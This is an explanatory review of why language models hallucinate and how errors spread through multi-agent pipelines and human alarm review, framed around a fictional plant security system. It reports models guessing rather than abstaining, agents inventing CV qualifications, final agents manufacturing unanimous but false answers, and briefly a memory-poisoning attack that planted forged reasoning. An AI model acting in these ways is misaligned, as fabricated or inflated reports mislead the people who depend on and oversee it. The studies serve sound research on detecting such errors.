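The argument about pretraining treats the model as a classifier. A trained model gives every possible statement a probability, so anyone could use it to sort statements by labelling as valid those whose probability exceeds a cut-off. If true and false statements are hard to tell apart, this sorting will make mistakes, and some false statements will have a high enough probability that the model sometimes produces them. For an equal mix of valid and false statements, the result is:

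share of errors generated ≥ 2 × (share misclassified) − V ÷ E − δ

V is the number of valid statements and E is the number of plausible false ones. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is close to zero for a calibrated model, whose probabilities match how often it is right.

For example, a person's birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so V ÷ E is about 0.003. If sorting misclassifies 10 per cent of birthday statements, a calibrated model will get at least about 20 per cent of them wrong, even if its training text contained no errors. Where facts follow no pattern, the theory also implies that the hallucination rate is at least the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. Kalai and colleagues built this on an earlier result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which didn't allow for a model that answers "I don't know".

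The details of an alert, such as what happened at the north fence at 02:14, are specific to one event and do not appear in the model's training text. The model must take them from the alert, generate a guess, or indicate that the information is missing.

In the second stage, post-training, developers try to correct errors from pretraining. Kalai and colleagues attribute models' continued guessing to how developers score their answers. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so guessing scores better than abstaining, however small p is. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited benchmarks that grade this way. It adds that language models used as graders often mark fluent false answers as correct.

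OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, abstained on 1 per cent of questions and got 75 per cent wrong, while GPT-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52 per cent and got 26 per cent wrong. If only correct answers count, o4-mini scores slightly higher, with 24 per cent against 22. If each wrong answer also loses a point, o4-mini scores much lower, with −51 points per 100 questions against −4.

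Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question itself. If a correct answer gains one point and a wrong answer loses L points, answering raises the expected score only when the probability of being right exceeds L ÷ (1 + L). At the plant, the model can abstain by passing the alert to a reviewer. If the penalty for a wrongful closure is 99 times the gain from a correct one, the model should close an alert only when the probability that it is harmless exceeds 99 per cent. The average alert has a 98.2 per cent probability of being harmless, so the base rate alone would not justify closing one.

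### Replies to the guessing account

Wei Xing argues in The Conversation that better scoring would not be enough, because users want confident answers and estimating uncertainty takes much more computation, which leaves companies selling to consumers with little incentive to change. This objection is weaker for a plant that handles only 509 alerts a day and has far more to lose from a wrong answer than a person chatting with a model at home.

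Other researchers doubt that any training method could eliminate hallucination. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can avoid it on all inputs. OpenAI maintains that hallucinations are not inevitable. The disagreement is partly about definitions, because Xu and colleagues count any mismatch with a correct reference function as hallucination. Under that definition, a model hallucinates if it answers "I don't know" when the reference function has an answer.

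A more practical disagreement is over whether models have the relevant facts when they make errors. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models often have these facts but follow a more familiar association instead. In one of their examples, a person wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking because short distances usually go with walking, even though the car has to be at the car wash.

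To test the idea, Hu and colleagues wrote short biographies that fitted two similar scientists, then added a fact that ruled one out. They also asked the models about the relevant facts separately. Eight model configurations from the GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek families chose the wrong scientist in 2.50 to 37.23 per cent of cases. In many of those cases, the model had answered the separate questions correctly. On 500 everyday problems similar to the car wash problem, the error rate was 3.6 per cent for Gemini, 8.8 for GPT, 16.2 for Claude and 36.4 for DeepSeek.

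These experiments are more persuasive than the accompanying theorem, which assumes that a question's wording does not shift the model's preference between the two candidate answers. That assumption almost immediately implies that the model favors the association more common in its training text.

The two accounts suggest different precautions for the plant. If models guess because training rewards it, the plant can penalise wrong closures more than abstentions. If Hu and colleagues are right, a model could have a valid permit in its input and still write "intruder", because stories that mention a person at a fence at two in the morning are usually about intruders. Adding more records to the alert wouldn't prevent that, so a separate check would have to compare the paragraph with the permit. Both causes could operate in the same model.

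### How often current models guess

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a peer-reviewed follow-up in *Nature*, tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on the 4,326 SimpleQA questions, stating the scoring rule each time. The models abstained more when errors carried higher penalties, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by answering nothing. These scores mean that fewer than 75 per cent of the answers each model gave were right at a penalty of 3, and fewer than 90 per cent at a penalty of 9.

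A simple safeguard was to have the model answer twice, compare the answers, and abstain if they disagreed. This improved every model's score at every penalty, but it lowered accuracy under ordinary scoring, which gives developers a reason not to use it. At the plant, the method might remove a detail that the model invents in only one answer, but it would do little about a misreading that occurs both times.

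Figures for newer models are harder to find. Live in the Future, a secondary website, quotes hallucination rates on the AA-Omniscience test of 86 per cent for GPT-5.5, 50 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7. The rate is the share of questions that a model answered wrongly instead of abstaining, among those it failed to answer correctly. GPT-5.5 answered 57 per cent of all questions correctly, so it answered about 37 per cent wrongly.

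The results show that models from several companies answer when they should abstain, but none of these percentages predicts how often a model will invent something about an alert. SimpleQA tests whether a model can recall facts, whereas the plant's model is given evidence. Yu and colleagues also warn against combining scores from different tests into one ranking, because the documents, protocols and judges differ.

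A model's stated confidence also needs testing before anyone relies on it. In the talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala (2025), one of Kalai's co-authors, argues that post-training destroys the calibration that models have after pretraining. However, *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites evidence that larger models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. The plant can check its own model by comparing confidence labels with outcomes. If the model marks 200 closures as 99 per cent certain and 10 turn out to be wrong, it was right 95 per cent of the time at that label.

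### A misread image and a unanimous answer

The next three studies follow errors through systems that generate text in several steps. One used medical images and texts from public test sets, another used company filings, and the third, a hiring study, used synthetic CVs. None used live sensor data. All three cover the generative stage, and the hiring study also includes a human reviewer.

*Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) examined systems in which several agents discuss a case and produce a joint answer. Each agent is an instance of a language model with an assigned role, such as radiologist or surgeon. The study covered six system designs, six sets of medical questions and 14,400 cases.

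The team first read 720 logs of such discussions and listed ten recurring failures. A language model then checked each case for those failures at fixed points, without interfering. Medical experts reviewed 200 of its positive verdicts and 200 of its negative ones. They rejected 48 of the positive verdicts and found 6 failures that the model had missed. About a quarter of the failures it reported may therefore not be real, so the rates below are estimates.

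Agents stated unsupported facts or misread an image in 16.63 per cent of cases overall and 36.14 per cent of cases in one set of radiology questions. They failed to use the required image or other input in 4.59 per cent of all cases, though a case can fall into both categories. For example, an agent asked about a structure marked on a tissue image gave a general statement about amyloid, a type of protein deposit, without examining the marked area.

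Misreadings tended to occur at the first step and persist through later ones. In one pathology case, the first agent chose the correct answer, A, but described the specimen label as a surgical clamp and the picture as a surgical opening. The other agents built on that description, and the group unanimously chose B, which was wrong. A test that scored only the first agent's answer would have marked it correct and failed to detect the false description.

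The agents rarely went back to the image during further discussion. They repeated their initial views in 98.42 per cent of cases, which is so common that repetition does little to identify the dangerous discussions. Conflicts remained unresolved in 9.33 per cent of cases. In one of these, agents drew opposite conclusions from the same sign, but a reviewing agent wrote that their analyses were consistent.

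The agent that writes the final answer can create agreement that was never there. Zhu and colleagues describe three ways in which this happens:

- It may treat a role as proof. In 28.76 per cent of cases it accepted a claim because of the speaker's title without checking the evidence. In one, it followed the agent labelled "Radiology" although two other specialists disagreed.
- It may drop a correct minority view, as happened in 5.11 per cent of cases. One agent correctly identified enlarged ventricles in a brain scan, but the final answer kept the majority's view that they were normal.
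- It may count matching answers whose reasons conflict. Three agents chose the same answer using incompatible rules for staging cancer, and the final summary called the difference a matter of terminology. Failures of this kind affected 5.48 per cent of cases.

Between the first and third attempts to write a joint answer, deference to roles rose from 35.30 to 68.75 per cent. Part of that rise may be due to harder cases, because not every discussion reaches a third attempt and those that do are probably more difficult. The study observed failures without removing them, so its results can't show how many wrong answers would have been right if the first agent had read the image correctly.

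Using several agents did not reliably improve on a single model's accuracy. Some combinations of design, model and question set did better, but many did worse where the single model was already strong. In one successful discussion recorded by the audit, about inserting breathing tubes in a helicopter, a reviewing agent objected that 30 attempts were too few to dismiss two dangerous misplacements. The agent had gone back to the study's data, which agents in the failed discussions seldom did.

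At the plant, one agent might describe the tarpaulin as a crouching person, and the agents for "perimeter security" and "threat assessment" might then agree. Three agents would have endorsed the claim, but only one would have examined the camera image. Zhu and colleagues found that a claim's origin becomes harder to see as the claim passes from one agent's answer into another's input, so the reviewer may not be able to tell how many agents examined the image.

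### 346 false figures in a financial pipeline

Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, deliberately inserted errors and followed them through four steps, whereas the medical audit studied errors that occurred on their own. A "researcher" agent extracted figures from company filings, an "analyst" calculated changes and ratios, a "writer" produced a report of 300 to 500 words, and a "reviewer" checked it for internal consistency. Each later agent received only the text from the agent before it, so the reviewer had no access to the filings.

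A false cost figure for Boeing shows how an error changes form. The true cost was $63.1 billion, but the researcher's output gives $71.2 billion. The analyst calculates an 8.3 per cent increase from the false figure, and the writer attributes the increase to supply-chain trouble. The reviewer finds the argument sound and approves it. Correcting the number at that point would leave the false cause in place.

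Singh and Pawar used 140 questions and inserted 346 false figures immediately after the first step. They changed dollar amounts and other large numbers by 15 to 40 per cent and percentages by 3 to 12 points. After every step, a language model, GPT-4o, judged whether claims looked suspicious, and a separate program compared numbers with reference values. GPT-4o had no access to the correct figures.

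| Text examined | Found by model judge | Found using reference values | Found by either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher's figures | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst's calculations | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer's report | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer's final version | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

Most of the decline occurred before the reviewer's step. The largest drop occurred when the analyst turned raw figures into calculations, and the second largest when the writer turned the calculations into prose. Singh and Pawar say that every false figure was detectable at the first step, but their results show that 97.7 per cent were.

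At the first step, the weakest of five judge models found 51.4 per cent of the false figures and the strongest, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, found 87.0 per cent. All five found false percentages fairly often, but false dollar amounts were harder to detect because a cost that is 15 per cent too high can still be plausible for a large company. Singh and Pawar estimate that even the strongest model would find only 60 to 65 per cent by the final step. They extrapolated this range from GPT-4o's decline and did not measure it.

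A separate experiment compared no checking, one check after the last agent, and a check at each of the three hand-offs. The checks were again programs with reference values. When a hand-off check found a false figure, it attached a correction for the next agent.

| Result | No checks | Check at the end | Check at each hand-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| False figures surviving | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
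| Reports free of false figures | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Quality score, 1 to 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

The hand-off checks made only one false objection in 266 interventions. But in 87 of those interventions the next agent removed the false figure without using the correct one, which left a gap in the report. Singh and Pawar attribute most of the lower quality score to such gaps. The score also measured only internal consistency, so a fluent report based on a false number could score higher than an accurate one with a number missing.

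### Whether timing matters most

Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of a pipeline's checks matters more than whether it checks its output at all. Their comparison can't establish this, because the end check ran after the last agent and could detect errors but not correct them. Since it left the report unchanged, the 2.3-point difference between the end check and no checking can only reflect variation between runs. The 42-point gap between the end check and the hand-off checks combines the benefit of checking early with the benefit of being able to correct errors.

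A fairer end check would send a faulty report back to the analyst or hold it for human review. Many errors would still have been detectable at that stage. In the first experiment, the program with reference values still found 67.1 per cent of the false figures in the final version. That experiment used a different model to write the reports, so the percentage doesn't apply exactly here, but it contradicts the claim that a late check no longer has the information it needs.

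The decline in detection is better evidence for checking early, though part of it may simply be due to agents leaving out false figures, which a judge then can't find. In the pipeline without checks, the share of false figures still in the text fell from 96.8 per cent after the first step to 60.7 per cent at the end. If the same happened in the first experiment, some of the 23.7 per cent of errors that neither checker found at the end were no longer in the text. But counting figures can also understate how much of an error survives, because a report that drops the $71.2 billion and keeps "significant cost headwinds" still contains the error's effect.

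The position of the errors also favoured the first hand-off check. Singh and Pawar inserted every false figure immediately before that check, while the figure was still a plain number. In a working pipeline, errors can start at any step, and the first check cannot catch a cause that the writer invents two steps later.

The tests also covered only numbers, and the checking programs had the correct values to compare them with. At the plant, a program could compare "no permit on record" with the status of the database query, or "three sensors" with the number that fired, but it would have no reference value for whether the shape at the fence was a person or whether that person carried bolt cutters. The tests left out changes of less than 5 per cent, and because the checkers tolerated differences of 2 per cent, they would miss changes smaller than that.

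The formula in the paper shows how repeated checks can disappoint. To predict survival, Singh and Pawar multiply the shares of errors that escape the three hand-off checks:

0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 = 0.106

The predicted survival was 10.6 per cent, and the measured survival was 16.2 per cent. The paper attributes the difference to numbers that the checks failed to match after agents had reformatted or rounded them.

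Multiplying these shares works only if each later check is as good at finding errors the earlier ones missed as it is at finding errors in general. The later checks did not meet this condition, since the first check found 75.4 per cent of the false figures and all three together found only 76.9 per cent. The second and third mostly found the same errors again. All three missed 23.1 per cent of the false figures, more than twice the prediction. They used the same matching method, so a number format that made one check miss a figure would tend to make the others miss it too, which makes the format a common cause. Survival was below 23.1 per cent, presumably because agents left out some of the undetected figures.

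Only 24.6 per cent of the false figures were still in the text when the third check ran, because the earlier checks had already led to the removal of most of them. The third check's low detection rate, 10.7 per cent, is therefore also less alarming than Singh and Pawar suggest. They take it as a sign that errors embedded in prose are nearly impossible to recover.

The experiment still supports placing a check where the original value is available and a correction can reach the next step. Such checks can add little delay, as the three together added about 0.9 seconds. A pipeline could also avoid some of the loss by passing on separate fields with their sources instead of free text, but Singh and Pawar didn't test that design.

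### Prompt rules and a human check

Errors arose in Takano's hiring pipeline without anyone inserting them. The pipeline rewrote a CV to suit a job advertisement, generated interview questions from the rewritten CV and gave feedback on the candidate's answers. Each of three conditions had 60 runs (ten synthetic CVs, two advertisements per CV and three repetitions), for 180 in all.

The first condition ran automatically with an ordinary prompt. The second added strict rules against unsupported additions, upgraded claims and disguised gaps. The third used the ordinary prompt, but a human reviewer corrected the text after the first and second steps, working from a list of true claims in a fixed order. Gemini 3.5 Flash, a language model from a different company, counted the unsupported claims in the rewritten CVs.

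| Condition | CVs with an unsupported claim | Unsupported claims per CV |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic | 96.7% | 6.80 |
| Prompt rules | 50.0% | 0.92 |
| Human review | 75.0% | 2.82 |
| Automatic, newer model | 90.0% | 4.65 |

The main runs used Claude Sonnet 4.6. The last row comes from a smaller test of Claude Fable 5 on 20 pairs of CVs and advertisements, and suggests that newer models don't solve the problem by themselves.

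Human review removed some errors much more reliably than others. It removed all six invented identities, but 10 of 22 errors involving dropped qualifiers remained, as did 111 of 244 new unsupported claims. The dropped qualifiers included "basic" and "prototype"; at the plant, the equivalents would be words such as "possible" or "unconfirmed". A reviewer comparing a fluent paragraph with a row of fields could easily overlook a missing qualifier. In one run, the review added an unsupported claim to a CV that had contained none.

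Takano also placed a requirement in each advertisement that the candidate didn't meet. Before review, the model's output falsely stated that the candidate met this requirement in 47.4 per cent of the measurable cases. Human review reduced this to 1.8 per cent, compared with 5.3 per cent under the prompt rules. A threat checklist could have a similar effect at the plant. If the model is instructed to report whether the intruder carried tools, it may report tools that weren't there.

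The prompt rules produced no invented identities or dropped qualifiers in 60 runs. The study nevertheless presents human review as the only guarantee against invented identities. The share of faulty CVs showed no statistically significant difference between the rules and human review, and nobody tested the two together.

Takano was the only reviewer, so the results describe one person following one procedure. They also cover only the CVs from the first step. An invented certificate could become the basis of an interview question and then of feedback, but the published results don't measure how often that happened. The audit of the language-model judge covered only 20 verdicts, of which 18 were correct.

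The automatic CVs scored higher for matching the job than those written under the rules, 4.88 against 4.55 out of 5, and Takano attributes the advantage partly to invented qualifications. A developer who chose between the prompts on that score alone would pick the one that produces more fabrications.

### When a summary returns as evidence

A false statement can outlast the case it came from. Circular reporting happens when a claim is copied into a second record and someone later treats that record as independent confirmation. Generative models make this easier because their summaries often go into the same files they later retrieve background from.

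Suppose the plant's system files its paragraph about the tarpaulin in the incident history as "unauthorised person at north fence". Five days later a fox sets off the vibration sensor there. The model retrieves the history and writes that this is the second intrusion in a week and may be reconnaissance. The system files that paragraph too. A reviewer who looks up the north fence now finds two matching reports, although neither event involved a person.

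The inflated odds come from the same double counting as the copied camera alert. But copies made by a generative model are harder to find, because each summary has different wording and may combine several cases, so a search for duplicate text won't connect them. Only provenance can connect them, and only if every summary keeps the identifiers of the original readings.

No study has directly measured how often systems reuse stored errors in ordinary use. Yu and colleagues found direct evidence of such reuse in only one setting, an attack in which researchers planted forged reasoning in a system's memory and the system later used it. This shows only that such reuse is possible. They also point out that a stored false claim does damage only if something reuses it before an independent check corrects it. They call for an experiment that plants supported, unsupported and refuted claims, varies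 whether a correction arrives, and measures how many of each the system reuses.

Singh and Pawar recommend checking a statement before it enters any lasting memory, since every agent that reads the memory later can repeat it. The plant could also label each stored summary as generated text, so that the fusion stage never counts it as a new observation. When the reviewer retrieves a summary, the system would show the original camera image beside it.

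Corrections need the same links. Yu and colleagues analyse a calculation in which a model gave the remainder of 1,024 divided by 33 as 29 instead of 1, then used the 29 in later multiplications. Changing only the final answer would have left the faulty steps in place. Similarly, if the plant corrects the tarpaulin report but not the fox report, the history will still describe a second intrusion with no record of a first.

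## How reviewers respond to false alarms and rare threats

At most 9 of the day's 509 alerts in the plant reviewer's queue are real. Psychologists studied how people respond to mostly false alerts long before generative models existed, so most of their experiments involve a detector and a person, with no generative model between them.

### Trusting the alarm and trusting the silence

Compliance is acting when an alarm system gives an alarm, and reliance is not checking when it gives none. Meyer (2001), in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, suggested this distinction after an experiment in which students used a warning indicator in a simulated production task. The students partly adjusted to how valid the warnings were, but they kept responding to invalid ones throughout.

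In theory, compliance should depend on the positive predictive value, because an alert deserves action only if it is likely enough to be real. Reliance should depend on the negative predictive value, which is the share of unflagged events that are harmless. False alarms mainly lower the positive predictive value, while misses mainly lower the negative predictive value. At the plant, the positive value is very low and the negative value is very high, so an ideal reviewer would doubt every alert and hardly ever look at an unflagged event.

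Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, a report that later became a journal article, tested whether people keep compliance and reliance separate. They had 32 students track a moving target with a joystick while watching a gauge for "system failures", readings outside a range that changed on every trial. The gauge was deliberately hard to read. After some practice, each student did 80 trials of 30 seconds, and half the trials contained a failure.

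One group of eight students had no aid, and another had an aid that was always right. The other two groups had aids that were right on 60 per cent of trials but erred in opposite directions, and the researchers told these students which kind of error to expect.

| Aid | True alerts | False alarms | Failures the aid missed | Students' response time | Students' sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
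| None | – | – | – | 0.82 s | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0.42 s | 3.20 |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 32 | 0 | 1.91 s | 2.04 |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 32 | 0.88 s | 2.61 |

Students whose aid gave false alarms were slower and less accurate than students with no aid. They agreed with 93 per cent of the true alerts but only 35 per cent of the false ones, so they were probably checking the gauge before answering. Misses did not reduce compliance. When the miss-prone aid sounded, students responded in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as those with the perfect aid.

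Reliance did not follow the theory. When the aid that gave false alarms was silent, its users tracked the target significantly worse than students with the perfect aid, which suggests that they were watching the gauge even though the aid never missed a failure. One explanation Dixon and colleagues offer is that false alarms are so noticeable that they reduce trust in the whole system.

Another possible explanation is that students looked at the gauge early to prepare for an alert, since this aid sounded on 72 of the 80 trials. Dixon and colleagues doubted this because these students took longer to decide once the alert sounded. The explanation remains possible, though, because a person can prepare for a hard judgement and still be slow to make it.

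### Whether false alarms always spread distrust

Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, removed some of this uncertainty by showing a signal even when there was no alarm. Sixty students looked at blurred grids of nine digits for two seconds each and reported whether a 3 was present. Before each grid, they saw either a red signal for "threat" or a green one for "no threat", and after each answer they were told whether they were right.

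Changing the share of correct green signals from 75 to 95 per cent had no effect on how students responded to red. But when only 75 per cent of red signals were correct, students gave green signals no measurable weight, even though 90 per cent of those were correct. They did use the green signals when 95 per cent of red signals were correct. False alarms had again reduced reliance, and this time the greater visibility of an alarm could not easily explain the effect. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may fear misses more than false alarms, and so stop relying on the absence of an alarm whenever they lose trust in the system for any reason.

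Two other studies suggest the opposite. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, had student pilots do a tracking task while watching a traffic display for aircraft on a collision course. In the first experiment, the alert missed 10 conflicts and gave 10 false alarms per 80 aircraft. In the second, with a lower alert threshold, it missed 4 and gave 16 false alarms. The second group of 12 pilots detected conflicts much better than the first (d′ of 3.38 against 1.89), and their tracking error was about 11 per cent lower.

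Wickens and Colcombe could not fully explain such a large improvement, and different people took part in each experiment. They also warned against extending the result to systems whose alerts are mostly false. About 70 per cent of the alerts in their second experiment were real, compared with 56 per cent of those from Dixon's false-alarm-prone aid and 1.8 per cent of those at the plant.

The other study, a dissertation titled *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024), found in a meta-analysis that people complied more as the positive predictive value rose and relied more as the negative predictive value rose. When an aid performed worse, they checked it more often. In an experiment with five groups of 25, people adjusted their responses to alarms and to silence separately, much as the theory recommends.

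Together, these studies make it likely that false alarms lower compliance, but how much they also lower reliance seems to vary with the task. If reliance falls at the plant, the reviewer may start checking unflagged events, nearly all of them harmless, and have less time for the alerts.

### Is it a mistake to ignore a system that cries wolf?

The cry-wolf effect is people's slower or weaker response to an alarm after many false ones. Whether it is a mistake depends on what else the person could do. With odds of about 1 to 55 that an alert at the plant is real, sending a guard at once would be reasonable only if ignoring a threat did more than about 55 times as much harm as a wasted trip. But opening the video takes only three minutes, so checking every alert takes less than three hours of work for each real threat in the queue. That is a small amount of time for a chemical plant, and the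 base rate alone would not justify skipping the check.

Laboratory studies support both sides. In Schuler's experiment, people's behaviour moved towards the theoretical optimum with practice, so part of what looks like a cry-wolf effect is sensible adjustment. But an average response rate that follows the share of true alarms does not necessarily show good judgement. If 60 per cent of alarms are real and a person has no other information, the best policy is to answer all of them or none, rather than 60 per cent. Which of the two is better depends on how much harm a missed threat does compared with an unnecessary response.

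People also ignore aids that they should follow. In Wiczorek and colleagues' experiment, a student who simply copied the better signals would have reached a d′ of 3.03, but students who could see both the signals and the grids reached only 2.05 in the first aided block and 2.39 in the second. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* describes a similar result for an aid with a d′ of 3. People using that aid performed nearly as badly as the least efficient models of combining evidence predicted. Pairs of people working together combined their judgements considerably more efficiently.

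### Alarms in control rooms and hospitals

In real control rooms, the cry-wolf effect is harder to find. In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined radar tracks around 497 alerts warning controllers that two aircraft might come too close. Although 47 per cent of the alerts were false, controllers at facilities with higher false-alert rates were no more likely to leave true alerts unanswered or respond to them late, and aircraft there did not lose separation more often.

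Controllers had often acted before the alert sounded, because they were already following the aircraft on radar. The finding is therefore less reassuring for the plant's reviewer than for controllers, since the reviewer may know nothing about an event until the alert arrives.

Other control rooms have far more false alarms. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62 per cent of conflict alerts and 91 per cent of low-altitude warnings in American en-route centres were nuisances. They based the estimate partly on how often controllers responded, so it can't be used to test whether controllers ignored alerts they should have answered.

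At a West African centre, experts classified 313 of 315 conflict alerts over 11 months as false, according to *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024). Controllers there have almost no reason to believe an alert, but alerts average fewer than one a day, so checking them all takes little time.

In hospitals, the number of alarms can overwhelm staff even when many are accurate. Alarm fatigue is the loss of sensitivity to alarms that comes from hearing too many. *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* cites averages of 950 to 987 alarms a day for intensive-care patients, about 40 an hour. It describes 70.8 per cent of these as valid and 15.3 per cent as false.

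By contrast, *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* cites false-alarm shares of 86 to 99.5 per cent for patient monitors. Differing definitions may explain part of the gap. If a patient's oxygen drops and recovers within seconds, the alarm is accurate but needs no action, so researchers could reasonably count it as either true or false.

The same paper cites evidence that nurses ignore alarms or inappropriately switch them off. It also reports that the US Food and Drug Administration and the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, have attributed fatal incidents to alarm fatigue. Even so, the nurses may not have had a better option. With 150 to 400 alarms per patient per day, a nurse who answered every one promptly might have time for little else.

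### 4,200 alerts before lessons

CBS News' *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system in schools* reports figures that school officials gave at a city council committee hearing about the Evolv weapons scanners at 27 Baltimore public high schools. The scanners process about 14,000 entries each morning, and roughly 30 per cent trigger an alert. That makes about 4,200 alerts a morning, or 156 per school, nearly all for items such as laptops, cans and drink containers. The scanners found no weapons in the previous school year and one BB gun in the year of the hearing.

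Over a 180-day school year, this rate would produce about 756,000 alerts. Staff who have found a laptop in hundreds of bags have good reason to expect another in the next, and a quick glance inside will nearly always seem to have been enough. The published figures don't measure how carefully staff search, so it is unknown whether their searches have become less thorough.

School officials suggest that so few weapons turn up because the scanners deter students from bringing them. The low count could also mean that students never brought many weapons or that the scanners missed some. The US Federal Trade Commission alleged that Evolv's scanners had failed to detect weapons in several schools. Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* describes one case in Utica, New York, where a student carried a hunting knife through the scanners in a backpack and, according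 to police, later stabbed a classmate.

Some products force reviewers to rely on the software. ZeroEyes, another company selling to schools, searches camera footage for guns and has people check each detection before it alerts the police. The company told Undark that these reviewers' screens stay blank until the software identifies a gun. Reviewers can therefore reject a false alarm but cannot notice a gun that the software misses.

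### Fewer alarms, or graded ones

An alert budget limits the number of alerts to what the reviewers can properly check. Suppose the plant's only reviewer can check 160 alerts in an eight-hour shift and recognises every real threat among them. If the reviewer picks 160 of the 509 alerts at random, they will find on average 2.8 of the 9 threats in the queue. If they check the 160 with the highest scores, they will find on average 7.8, based on the bell curves used earlier.

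Under the budget, the plant misses about one more threat a day than if it checked everything, but it finds nearly three times as many as it would by skipping at random. These figures are calculations for one fictional sensor, and the advantage disappears if the scores are wrong, for example because the fusion stage has counted one report three times.

A graded alarm, also called a likelihood alarm, indicates how probable a threat is instead of only sounding or staying silent. This should let people save their attention for serious cases, but experimental support is mixed. Wickens and Colcombe tested an alert with a middle level for close calls and found no general benefit. In their first experiment, pilots' tracking error was about 7 per cent higher with the graded alert than with the ordinary one. The graded alert sped up responses when tracking was easy but slowed them when it was hard,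 which is when people would most need help.

Wickens and Colcombe also cite two earlier studies in which graded alerts helped, one of them when participants' other task was difficult. In Schuler's work, people who were told how likely the alarms were to be right adjusted slightly faster than those who had to learn it from experience. The aid in *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* gave a level of certainty with every judgement, but people still underused the aid. A plant that adds grades to its alerts should therefore test whether reviewers work better with them.

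### When an aid is worse than none

A widely cited rule of thumb, from Wickens and Dixon (2007), is that an aid that is right less than about 70 per cent of the time is more likely to harm performance than to help it. *Separation Management*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration by Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), describes how Wickens and Dixon arrived at this figure. They took 35 comparisons from 16 studies and scored each by whether people did significantly better or worse with the aid than without it. They fitted a straight line to the scores, and the line crossed zero at a reliability of 0.70, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.63 to 0.77.

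Rein and colleagues repeated the analysis with 34 comparisons from 12 studies, using the size of each effect instead of whether it was significant. Their line was:

effect size = 7.11 × reliability − 4.64

The line crosses zero at 0.65, which is consistent with the earlier estimate, but the confidence interval runs from 0.39 to 0.72. Only two of the 12 studies found any harm from an aid. Both came from the same research group and used similar tasks, and one was the experiment by Dixon and colleagues with the joystick and the gauge. Without those two studies, the data would contain no crossing point.

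The measure itself is a bigger problem for the plant. Reliability here means overall accuracy, which is as poor a guide for rare threats as it was for the polygraph. The plant's sensor easily passes the test, with about 95 per cent accuracy, because it correctly raises no alarm for so many harmless events. Rein and colleagues had the same problem with software that predicts conflicts between aircraft. The software passed when they counted all the pairs of aircraft for which it had correctly predicted no conflict, but failed when they left those pairs out.

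They found no reliable link between positive predictive value and whether an aid helped. In one of the studies they reviewed, only 23 per cent of an aid's alerts were real, yet students searched better with it than without. A low positive predictive value therefore doesn't make an aid useless, but none of the known values in the studies were as low as the plant's 1.8 per cent.

### Why people miss what they rarely see

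Even a reviewer who opens every alert may fail to recognise the real ones. In a 2005 experiment, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search images for a target. When they cut the share of images with a target from 50 to 1 per cent, people missed 30 per cent of the targets, up from 7 per cent, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

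*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that researchers have found the effect in trained radiologists and in airport security officers of the US Transportation Security Administration, as well as in students in a laboratory. Both professional groups look for very rare targets. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of targets well below 1 per cent in both cancer screening and baggage checks.

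*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30 per cent for radiologists and 95 per cent for baggage screeners. These figures don't isolate the effect of rarity, because well-hidden weapons and faint tumours would be hard to find even if they were common.

People miss more targets when targets are rare, partly because they require more evidence before reporting one. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that this change reduces both hits and false alarms. Under signal detection theory, the change is optimal if a miss and a false alarm do equal harm. At 50 per cent prevalence, a person should then report a target as soon as the evidence favours one, but at 1 per cent the evidence must be 99 times as probable with a target as without one. The change is a mistake when a miss does far more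 harm than a false alarm, as with a bomb in a suitcase.

A change of threshold is only part of the explanation. The same review describes people looking at fewer objects in each image and deciding sooner that nothing is there. They can then miss a weapon because they never looked at the corner containing it.

At the plant, 1.8 per cent of the alerts in the queue are real, close to the lowest target rate in the 2005 experiment. If the reviewer missed 30 per cent of them, the pipeline's recall would fall from 0.90 to 0.63, even if the model wrongly closed no cases. The 30 per cent comes from a different kind of search and may not apply to fence videos, so the plant would have to measure its own reviewers' miss rate.

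### Test threats and fresh eyes

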